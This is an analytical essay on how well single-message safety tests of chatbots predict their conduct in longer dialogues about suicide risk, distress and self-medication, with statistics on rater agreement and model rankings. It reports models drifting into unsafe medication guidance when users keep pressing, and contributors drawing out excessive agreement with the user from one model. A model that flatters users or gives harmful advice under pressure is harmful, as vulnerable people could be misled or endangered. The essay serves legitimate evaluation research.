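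No repeat of the experiment with newer models seems to have appeared. Newsmax reports that the team plans a similar study in other countries and languages and over time. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson cited internal company data to say that current models are significantly better at health questions than the one tested. One of the researchers answered this kind of objection in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, writing that triage studies with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Neither statement replaces repeating the experiment with real users. The old models could already name a relevant condition in 94.9% of the written cases, so more medical knowledge alone could not add much. A newer model would have to improve results mainly by asking for missing facts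 and giving advice that is harder to misread, and current models may well do this better.

### Who plays the user

Researchers can supply the user's turns in a test dialogue in several ways, each of which lets them control some aspects of the conversation but changes others.

| Test user | What researchers control | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted user | Every user message | The user can't answer questions or react to the reply |
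| Simulated user | The facts and the instructions, in as many dialogues as needed | The user may repeat itself, vary too little or ignore its instructions |
| Actor or clinician in a role | The facts and the general manner | The player knows that nobody is in danger |
| Member of the public with an invented case | The case and the right answer | The person reads about symptoms instead of having them |
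| Real user | Almost nothing | The setting is real, but nobody knows what the user left out or what the right reply was |

A script gives every model the same user messages, so a message may not fit the model's previous reply. Before scoring any models, *DistressBench* tested 18 of its scripts on four models and met its requirement that at least 90% of the transitions remain plausible. However, nearly all of its multi-turn scripts have only three user messages, and fixed messages can't show how a model adapts to someone who escalates in response to its replies.

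Scripts can also include the vagueness that other tests leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses four conversations written by physicians, which open with incomplete, misspelled messages that make the problem sound harmless. The risk emerges over later turns, and the researchers check whether the model asks the key questions first and corrects unsafe plans. Four scripts can reveal a weakness, but they are too few to show how common it is.

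A simulated user can answer questions, so it allows fair comparisons between questioners. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns each. The physicians found the diagnosis in 48% of cases, using about seven turns on average, and the models in 27%, using about twelve. Any lack of realism in the patient applied to both groups, so the comparison is more trustworthy than either percentage. It could still mislead if the simulated patient responded better to the way physicians phrase questions.

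Simulated users don't always follow their instructions. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined this for VERA-MH, an automated test in which language models play people at different levels of suicide risk. Clinicians read the conversations and rated each user's risk and how openly the user disclosed it. Their risk ratings matched the instructed level 71.6% of the time, and most of the mismatched ratings were lower than that level. Their disclosure ratings matched only 36.5% of the time, when guessing on the three-level scale would have matched about a third of the time.

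A low-disclosure user in that version of VERA-MH was therefore not reliably harder to read than a high-disclosure one, even though models are most likely to miss risk in guarded users. On average, the clinicians rated the realism of the users' presentation 3.4 out of 5 and that of their way of communicating 2.9. They complained mainly of repetition, and the developers have since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already said. Doctors gave the simulated users in SIM-VAIL higher ratings. But a high rating shows only that a message looks plausible to a reader. Bean and colleagues' comparison with human participants is a stricter check, because it tests whether simulated users lead to the same results as people.

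Actors fall between simulated users and patients. The trainee telephone counsellors described earlier took calls from actors, and therapists played clients in the tests of OLMo-2. A good actor reacts to a clumsy reply as a hurt person might, which a script can't do. But in a text chat the model doesn't get the actor's voice or hesitation, so much of the advantage over a well-written simulation disappears. Actors also cost too much to use for thousands of conversations.

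Bean and colleagues used real people, which makes their dialogues more realistic than a simulation in one way, but the participants were not ill. They earned £2.25 each, and the researchers acknowledge that the design left out the urgency and stress of having life-threatening symptoms. Ethan Goh of Stanford University similarly told CNA that people may talk differently about their own health than about made-up scenarios. The cases also stayed the same during the conversation, and participants had no reason to play down symptoms or demand agreement, so these were not escalating dialogues.

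Conversations with actual users avoid these distortions, but no two people send the same messages, so an apparent difference between two products may come from their users. Researchers also can't deliberately give a suicidal person a worse reply to test its effect. Real transcripts are still useful for checking the other methods. Bentley and colleagues suggest using them to judge how realistic simulated users are and to see whether their scoring works the same way on real and simulated conversations.

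### Scoring the whole dialogue or the last reply

The scoring rule can create a gap between single-turn and multi-turn results, even when the dialogues are realistic. *DistressBench* has 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, each with its own checklist. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user messages. A language model drafted most of the checklists from their notes, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many more. A typical criterion is that the reply names a specific crisis line. Three LLM judges vote on whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score is the share of criteria met, weighted by importance.

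The researchers don't call the lower multi-turn average a decline over turns, partly because the multi-turn tasks are harder and their checklists stricter. The judges also score only the last reply, which follows earlier replies that the model wrote itself. The gap would show a decline only if those earlier replies lowered the score, and the data can't separate that effect from the differences in tasks and checklists.

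Scoring only the last reply can also penalise a model for not repeating itself. In a sample of 200 conversations where the model had recognised the crisis but missed a recommended resource, 21% of the multi-turn cases had a route to human help in an earlier reply but not in the last one. When the researchers gave credit for meeting a criterion at any turn, another 13.5% of criteria counted as met. If those criteria carried average weight, this would more than close the gap of 0.058, since single-turn tasks have no earlier turns to gain credit from.

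Under the more generous rule, the judges' agreement with clinicians fell from a kappa of 0.810 to 0.612. This doesn't settle which rule is better, because the researchers had told the clinicians to grade the last reply. A crisis number given at turn 1 may be enough for someone who wrote it down, but someone who is more desperate by turn 3 may need to see it again.

In the turn-by-turn analysis that the researchers withdrew, three clinicians rated 492 individual replies for safety on a three-point scale and judged whether each was fit to send. Their agreement was low, which could be because single turns are harder to grade than final replies or because the clinicians answered different questions about them. Deciding whether a reply names a crisis line is easier than deciding how safe it is.

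Kappa can also be low when raters mostly agree. It compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

The clinicians gave the same verdict 85.9% of the time on criteria about avoiding a moralising tone, but they judged these criteria met in about 90% of cases. Two people who said "met" 90% of the time at random would agree in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of cases. Correcting for this chance agreement gives (0.859 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.22, close to the reported 0.206. If nearly all of the 492 replies seemed safe, the same effect could explain part of the low agreement on them. The analysis would still have a problem, because ratings that hardly vary can't be used to find where a conversation went wrong.

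DistressBench has a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which contributors tried to make one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, behave badly. They found at least one violation in 18 of them, most often excessive agreement with the user. Because the contributors were looking for failures, the result doesn't estimate how often ordinary long conversations contain violations. They labelled each conversation as a whole, so the labels don't show when the first violation occurred.

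### Clinicians who agree and clinicians who don't

Clinicians can agree well about longer conversations. In the VERA-MH study, three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. They judged whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of its role. They rated each of these as best practice, weak but fairly harmless, high potential for harm, or not relevant. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

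Agreement between the main LLM judge, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. This doesn't show that GPT-4o judges better than a clinician, because a majority vote removes some of the errors of individual raters. When the researchers treated GPT-4o as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. The four LLM judges they tried missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that the majority classed as having high potential for harm.

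Multi-turn scoring revealed a failure that a recognition test would not show. In 144 of 270 ratings, the clinicians criticised the chatbots for failing to find out whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. They criticised the chatbots for overlooking signs of risk in only 4. A model that labels risky messages correctly could therefore still fail to ask about the user's safety, which the rest of the conversation depends on.

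Other clinicians might agree less often, because all six raters worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH and employed the researchers. They also trained together and received feedback between rounds. Even so, when two of them disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other.

Three psychiatrists agreed much less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). They rated 360 single replies from four models on eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm, using a five-point scale. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than between raters. It was 0.269 overall and ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on the individual factors.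 *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of rater agreement in AI evaluation, describes this as the most disagreement in the highest-stakes domain it covers. At the other extreme, annotators checking task descriptions in a benchmark for web-browsing agents reached a kappa of 0.83.

Interviews with the psychiatrists explain some of the disagreement. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and another checked first whether the reply would encourage the user to seek help. The strictest looked first for cultural context and a clear statement of the AI's limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, mostly because the replies didn't remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The most lenient gave 170 replies a 4 for boundaries, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2.

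Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies and that averaging the ratings produces a compromise none of the experts holds. A more specific rubric could still have made the boundary ratings consistent by stating whether a reply must include the reminder. VERA-MH's rubric does this and treats a missing reminder as a minor fault. But a psychiatrist who considers the reminder essential would still disagree with that choice of rubric, and a high agreement figure would not reflect this disagreement.

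The replies may also explain part of the difference between 0.77 and 0.269, because the intraclass correlation is low when all the replies are similar in quality, even if raters differ by only a fraction of a point. The psychiatrists' ratings deviated from their shared average by about half a point on the five-point scale, most for replies about hallucinations (0.602) and suicidal thoughts (0.598) and least for ADHD (0.461). VERA-MH's conversations, by contrast, ranged from users with no suicide risk to users in immediate danger.

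One of Jafari and colleagues' arguments for a coherent philosophy is hard to check because they describe 5 as the best score on every factor but later interpret high scores on the harm factors as more harm. The strictest psychiatrist averaged above 4.7 on those factors, which could mean that this rater considered the replies either the most dangerous or the safest.

Their study involved no dialogues, so poor agreement is not limited to long conversations. Single-turn scores that depend on expert opinion can be just as unreliable, which also weakens a comparison between them and dialogue scores.

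### How unreliable scores weaken a correlation

Unreliable scores can make a real relationship hard to detect, which may have happened with the interview ratings of crisis line applicants. Psychologists call this attenuation, and the formula for it also applies to scores on single questions and dialogues.

Suppose the true correlation between an item score and conduct in dialogue is 0.8, the item score has a reliability of 0.9, and the dialogue score has a reliability of 0.4. The expected observed correlation between the two scores is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.48. Someone who squared the observed correlation would conclude that the item test explains 23% of the variation in conduct, when the true figure is 64%.

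The next table keeps the true correlation at 0.8 and the item score's reliability at 0.9. For the dialogue score's reliability, it uses agreement figures from the three studies. Kappa and alpha are only rough substitutes for reliability, and the psychiatrists rated single replies rather than whole dialogues, so the last column is only illustrative.

| Raters | Agreement | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
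| DistressBench clinicians, individual turns | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| One of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists | 0.269 | 0.39 |
| Average of the three psychiatrists | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| DistressBench clinicians, final replies | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| VERA-MH clinicians | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Averaging scores from more raters improves reliability if the raters' errors are random. The average of k raters, each with reliability R, has a reliability of kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R). With R at 0.269, the average of three psychiatrists has a reliability of 0.525, the figure Jafari and colleagues report, and reaching 0.8 would take eleven psychiatrists. If psychiatrists disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, the average of eleven would be stable but might not represent what any of them considers a safe reply.

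The formula also doesn't cover errors that affect both scores in the same way. If the same LLM judge scores the single questions and the dialogues, and it gives long replies higher scores, a model that writes long replies will do well on both, which can make the correlation too high. In *DistressBench*, longer replies to the same task tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43), though this may be partly because useful content, such as a crisis line and a safety plan, makes a reply longer. Using a different judge for each test would reduce errors that only one judge makes, but both judges may still overrate long replies.

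An observed correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reliability of both scores. If the item score has a reliability of 0.9 and correlates at 0.40 with dialogue ratings from a single psychiatrist, the formula implies a true correlation of about 0.81. If the dialogue ratings instead had a reliability of 0.77, the same observed correlation would imply a true correlation of only about 0.48.

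## Whether item scores rank systems or set bounds on their behaviour

An item score that poorly predicts how often a system will fail in dialogue might still show which of two systems is safer, or guarantee that a system will do at least as well in dialogue as on single messages.

### Thirteen models on two tracks

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* compares 13 open-weight models on 715 single messages and 100 dialogues with four user messages each. An LLM judge scored every reply or dialogue from −2, for clearly helping with something dangerous, to +2, for a safe and helpful answer. The models ranked similarly by average score on single messages and dialogues, with a rank correlation of 0.732. But GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single messages to first in dialogue, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

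The paper gives no confidence interval for the correlation. With 13 models, a standard approximation (Fisher's transformation) gives a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.91, so the true correlation could be fairly weak or very strong. The uncertainty is probably greater than this, because the models come from only four families and models from the same family tend to behave alike.

The change of leader is unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-4-32B led in dialogue with an average of 1.31, and its interval of 1.06 to 1.54 overlaps no other model's. InternLM2.5-20B led just as clearly on single messages but came third in dialogue.

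Four weak models account for much of the correlation, because they took the last four places on both tracks. Among the other nine, the correlation is only about 0.20. Of the 78 pairs of models, 61 had the same order on both tracks. Among the nine better models, only 20 of 36 pairs did, which is little better than chance. Leaving out the extremes lowers almost any correlation, but a buyer who has already rejected the worst models has to choose among the rest.

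Rankings were somewhat more stable in a test of medication advice. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) gave eight models 500 conversations in which a seriously ill user announces a plan to treat themselves and asks for help with medication. The user then makes two more requests with the same aim, for example by posing a hypothetical or asking about someone else. The researchers ranked the models by how often the first reply gave unsafe guidance, and again by how often a conversation with a safe first reply became unsafe later. The two rankings correlated at 0.81, and 24 of the 28 pairs of models kept their order.

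With only eight models, Fisher's approximation gives an interval of about 0.25 to 0.96. The second ranking also excludes every conversation that began with an unsafe reply. A model with many unsafe first replies was therefore ranked on fewer scenarios, which may have been easier.

### The same request with and without a conversation

The two tracks of the Chinese benchmark contain different scenarios, so a model's rank could change because of the topics rather than the conversation. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *TURNWISE* by keeping the final request the same. They took instructions from AlpacaEval, a widely used single-turn test of chat models, and placed each at the end of a conversation with up to eight user messages on related topics. Every message makes sense by itself, so a model can answer the final instruction without seeing the earlier ones.

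An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, then made two kinds of comparison. In the first, it chose between the model's reply at the end of the conversation and an older GPT-4 model's reply to the instruction alone. Using the same baseline for every model puts them all on one scale. In the second, it chose between the model's reply at the end of the conversation and the same model's reply to the instruction alone. If the conversation made no difference, the reply at the end of the conversation would win half of these second comparisons. The table gives the percentage of each kind that this reply won.

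| Model | Single-turn, against GPT-4 | Multi-turn, against GPT-4 | Multi-turn, against own single-turn reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | 41.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
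| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |

Nine of the ten models won fewer than half of the comparisons with their own single-turn replies. But the order of all ten on the common scale hardly changed. The first two columns have a rank correlation of about 0.98, and only two of the 45 pairs switch places. Single-turn scores were much worse at predicting which models would do well against their own single-turn replies. The correlation between the first and last columns is about 0.39, which could be due to chance with only ten models.

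The two results fit together if a model's dialogue score D is its single-turn score S minus a loss L. Model A, which leads model B on single messages, stays ahead in dialogue if

S_A − S_B > L_A − L_B

A stays ahead only if its lead is larger than any extra loss it suffers. The single-turn scores in the table span 72 points, while the change between the first two columns ranges from a loss of 7.7 points to a gain of 2.4, so most leads were too large to disappear. Models with similar single-turn scores could still change order.

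Training can also change how far a model's score drops from single-turn to multi-turn tests while barely changing the single-turn score. Graf and colleagues trained an intermediate version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 additional synthetic conversations. Its multi-turn score against GPT-4 rose from 10.0% to 24.1%, while its single-turn score rose only from 23.9% to 25.1%. A developer who compared the two versions on single messages would have seen little reason to prefer the second.

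These were ordinary requests without pressure or signs of risk, and the final request never depended on the earlier turns. The models also continued conversations in which GPT-4 had written the earlier replies, which keeps the comparison exact but may hide part of the loss. *RMTBench* (2025), a benchmark of role-playing conversations, reports that tests with preset replies tended to overestimate performance compared with conversations in which the models wrote every reply.

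### Six models and five scattered remarks

Losses varied much more between systems when Peart and colleagues spread five signs of distress over an everyday conversation instead of putting them in one message. They don't report a rank correlation. The ranks in the next table are calculated from their rounded percentages of replies that met the support workers' standard.

| Model | One message | Spread out | Rank, one message | Rank, spread out | Difference in rank |
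|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The usual formula for the rank correlation of n models, where d is each model's difference in rank, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

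The squared differences add up to 16.5, so ρ is 1 − 99/210, or about 0.53. Correcting for the tie between GPT-5.5 and Grok lowers it to 0.52. With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

The two Claude models stay ahead of the rest. If the order in dialogue were random, these two would have a one-in-15 chance of taking the top two places. But Anthropic developed both, so the result may reflect one developer's approach rather than two independent successes. The order of the other four changes. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 20 points when the remarks came in one message, but fell behind when they were spread across a dialogue because its score dropped 23 points more than DeepSeek's. The new order means little, since the four models' scores in dialogue are only three points apart.

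An ordinary correlation, which uses the percentages instead of the ranks, is about 0.89 for the same six models. It is higher because it mostly reflects the wide gap between the Claude models and the other four. The single-message scores are reliable enough here for choosing between a Claude model and one of the others, but not between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek.

The rank correlation also depends on the pass mark, rising to about 0.78 if gentle signposting is enough to pass. With that pass mark, four models score 100% when all the remarks come in one message. Two of them, Opus and DeepSeek, score 99% and 68% when the remarks are spread out, a difference the single-message test can't detect.

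Even multi-turn tests don't all rank models in the same order. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) ranks 22 models on six conversational abilities. The ranking for keeping track of changing constraints correlated at only 0.47 to 0.64 with the rankings for four of the other five. One item score can't predict several different rankings equally well, so anyone who claims that it ranks models by their conduct in dialogue has to specify which kind of conduct they mean.

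### The claim of a lower bound

A bound on a system's behaviour would be useful even if item scores did not rank systems reliably. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes single-turn evaluation as "a conservative and clinically meaningful lower bound on model performance". Its test contains 608 real messages in Chinese about suicide, self-harm and despair. An LLM judge scores each reply out of five, with one point each for showing empathy, offering coping strategies, asking about the person's concerns, checking for risk and referring the person to other help.

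They argue that in a crisis, the first reply is often the first and sometimes the only chance to prevent immediate harm. This is a good reason to test the first reply, but it doesn't show that later replies will be at least as good, because the model may improve or get worse if the person keeps talking.

Whether a first reply sets a bound depends on what the graders count. Some criteria require a model to do something at least once, such as ask about suicide or give a crisis number. If a dialogue opens with the same message as the item, a model that gives the number in its first reply has met the criterion whatever happens next, and a model that doesn't may still give it later. So the first-turn score is a lower bound on the share of dialogues that meet the criterion.

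Other criteria require a model never to do something, such as describe a suicide method. A model that does so in its first reply fails the whole dialogue, and one that doesn't may still fail at turn 8, so the first-turn score is an upper bound on the share of dialogues that pass. Cai and colleagues mostly reward things that a model could also do later, so their claim is more plausible for their own criteria than for harmful advice. Even for those criteria, the claim holds only if asking about suicide at turn 9 counts as much as asking at turn 1.

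In the medication test, the share of conversations that began with a safe reply was an upper bound far above the share that also avoided unsafe guidance later. Of the 4,000 conversations that Jamil and Schmitt collected, 2,915 (73%) began with a safe reply. The model later gave unsafe guidance in 1,789 of those (61.4%), so only 1,126 conversations (28% of the total) had a safe start and no unsafe guidance afterwards. The share of safe starts that later turned unsafe ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 495 of the 2,521 conversations with unsafe guidance at the second turn, the model returned to a safe reply at the third, but the user already had the guidance by then.

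The most alarming message in an escalating dialogue usually comes late. Logic alone then doesn't establish that a the score for that message sent alone is a lower or an upper bound on behaviour in dialogue, so the scores have to be compared directly. When Liu and colleagues sent each message alone, systems gave timely and appropriate help in 41.7% of cases, compared with 50.0% in real dialogue. This is consistent with a lower bound, since a system can look worse than it is when it sees a message without its context. But the difference of 8.3 percentage points has an interval from −12.5 to 25.0, so systems could also do worse in dialogue. For the acute fifth message, they did slightly better when it was sent alone.

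In the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Peart and colleagues, systems did better on average when a single prompt gathered all the signs than they did in dialogue, so scores on such prompts are not a conservative estimate of performance in dialogue. An average can also hide exceptions, and a developer who wants to rely on a lower bound needs it to hold for their own model, not just for several models taken together.

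### Items as a screen

One practical advantage of items over dialogues is that they cost less to run. At each turn of a dialogue, a model processes the whole conversation so far. If every turn adds the same amount of text, a 21-turn dialogue requires the model to process 231 times as much text as a single turn (1 + 2 + … + 21), although reusing earlier results reduces the computation. Because of the cost, Peart and colleagues repeated each version of their conversation only 30 times with most models, compared with 100 times with the three cheaper ones.

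Items also give more precise scores for the same effort. In the Chinese benchmark, each model wrote 715 replies to single messages and 400 in dialogues. InternLM2.5-20B's confidence interval was 0.17 points wide on single messages and 0.53 in dialogues, partly because the judge gave each dialogue only one score.

Single-question tests also allow more exact comparisons between models. Every model receives the same text, and a researcher can change one word and see what difference it makes. In a dialogue, even a scripted user can't keep the input identical, because each model's input includes its own earlier replies.

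These advantages suit a screen, a quick first test that removes weak systems before the expensive dialogues begin. The Chinese benchmark shows how this could work if the pass mark were an average score of zero. Four models averaged below zero on single messages, and all four also did so in dialogue. Of the nine that passed, three averaged below zero in dialogue. For these models, failing the screen therefore reliably predicted a negative average in dialogue, but passing did not reliably rule one out.

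The results of Peart and colleagues show a similar pattern. Four models met the standard less than 60% of the time when the remarks were in one message, and all four met it at most 6% of the time when the remarks were spread out. A message that contains every sign of risk is a relatively easy test, since the model doesn't have to remember anything or ask questions. A model that fails it is unlikely to do well when the same signs are harder to find. Because the test is easy, its score is useful for screening out weak models but is a poor predictor of success.

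Failures also deserve more weight for a statistical reason. One harmful reply proves that the model can produce it, but a model that passes an item 30 times out of 30 could still have a true failure rate of almost 10% on that item, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 passes in a row, and even then the result applies only to that item.

A screen is unfair if its items are harder than the conversations. If an item withholds a necessary measurement and forbids questions, as in the triage tests, the screen may reject a model that would have asked for it. A fair item contains every fact the model needs and leaves it free to give the right reply. The screen also needs some harmless messages. The Chinese benchmark contains only risky scenarios, so it can't detect a model that treats harmless requests as dangerous.

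Finally, the items have to cover behaviour on which models differ. Nearly every model would pass a screen limited to moralising. In *DistressBench*, the median model met 98.2% of the criteria about not moralising but only 46.0% of those about de-escalating the crisis. On de-escalation, the best model met 74.6%.

### Designing a validation study

A study of how well item scores predict behaviour in dialogue would have to combine features that existing studies have only separately. The researchers would first fix the criterion, including the behaviour to predict, the turn by which it must occur (as Liu and colleagues did) and the pass mark. Otherwise, a researcher with the six-model data could report a rank correlation of either 0.52 or 0.78 by choosing the pass mark afterwards.

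Next, they would write each scenario in matched versions: the last message alone, all the disclosures in one message, and the same disclosures spread over a dialogue. All versions would use the same instructions, and each model would write all its own replies in the dialogues. The study would also include control conversations that need no intervention.

Testing whether item scores rank systems would require many systems. If the correlation of 0.732 came from 50 models instead of 13, its confidence interval would narrow from 0.30–0.91 to about 0.57–0.84. Developers may not offer 50 unrelated models, but researchers could include the same model with different system prompts or in different apps, since these can behave differently. The analysis would then have to treat systems from the same developer as related.

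A high correlation across very different systems may also reflect general ability. Two of the four weakest models in the Chinese benchmark were the smallest, with 1.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers should therefore check whether the safety items predict conduct in dialogue better than a model's size or general benchmark score does, since otherwise the items add nothing to the forecast.

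Repeated runs show how much a system's behaviour varies within one scenario, but they can't replace a wide range of scenarios. Peart and colleagues collected thousands of conversations from nine scenarios, and a tenth might have produced a different pattern. Jamil and Schmitt reflected this uncertainty in their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios, keeping all the models' replies to each scenario together.

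Small differences in score shouldn't count as differences in rank. *DistressBench* includes three runs of each of its 25 models, but only 11 of the 24 gaps between neighbouring models were statistically clear, so it sorts the models into 12 bands. A validation study could treat models in the same band as tied, so that a chance reversal in their order wouldn't count against the items. It would also need enough replies and dialogues graded twice to correct for unreliable scores.

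The last requirement is a test on new material. The researchers would use some scenarios to work out how item scores relate to dialogue scores, then publish forecasts for scenarios and systems they had held back. *DistressBench* already keeps half its tasks private to detect models that have learned the public ones.

The forecasts would have to beat simple rules. For the six models, assuming that scores stay the same when the remarks are spread out gives an average error of 28 percentage points. Subtracting 28 points from every score still leaves an average error of about 14, even though that correction is calculated from the results it is meant to predict. The researchers could judge forecasts of rank by the share of model pairs they put in the right order. For individual cases, they could check whether a system fails more often in dialogues when it has also failed the matching items.

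Such a study, with 40 systems, 60 scenarios and five runs, would collect 24,000 replies to single messages, since each scenario has two single-message versions. It would also collect 12,000 dialogues, or 240,000 replies if each dialogue had 20 turns. This is feasible, since Peart and colleagues collected more than 150,000 replies for their study. Grading would be harder to pay for, because clinicians would have to read enough of the dialogues to show that an LLM judge can score the rest.
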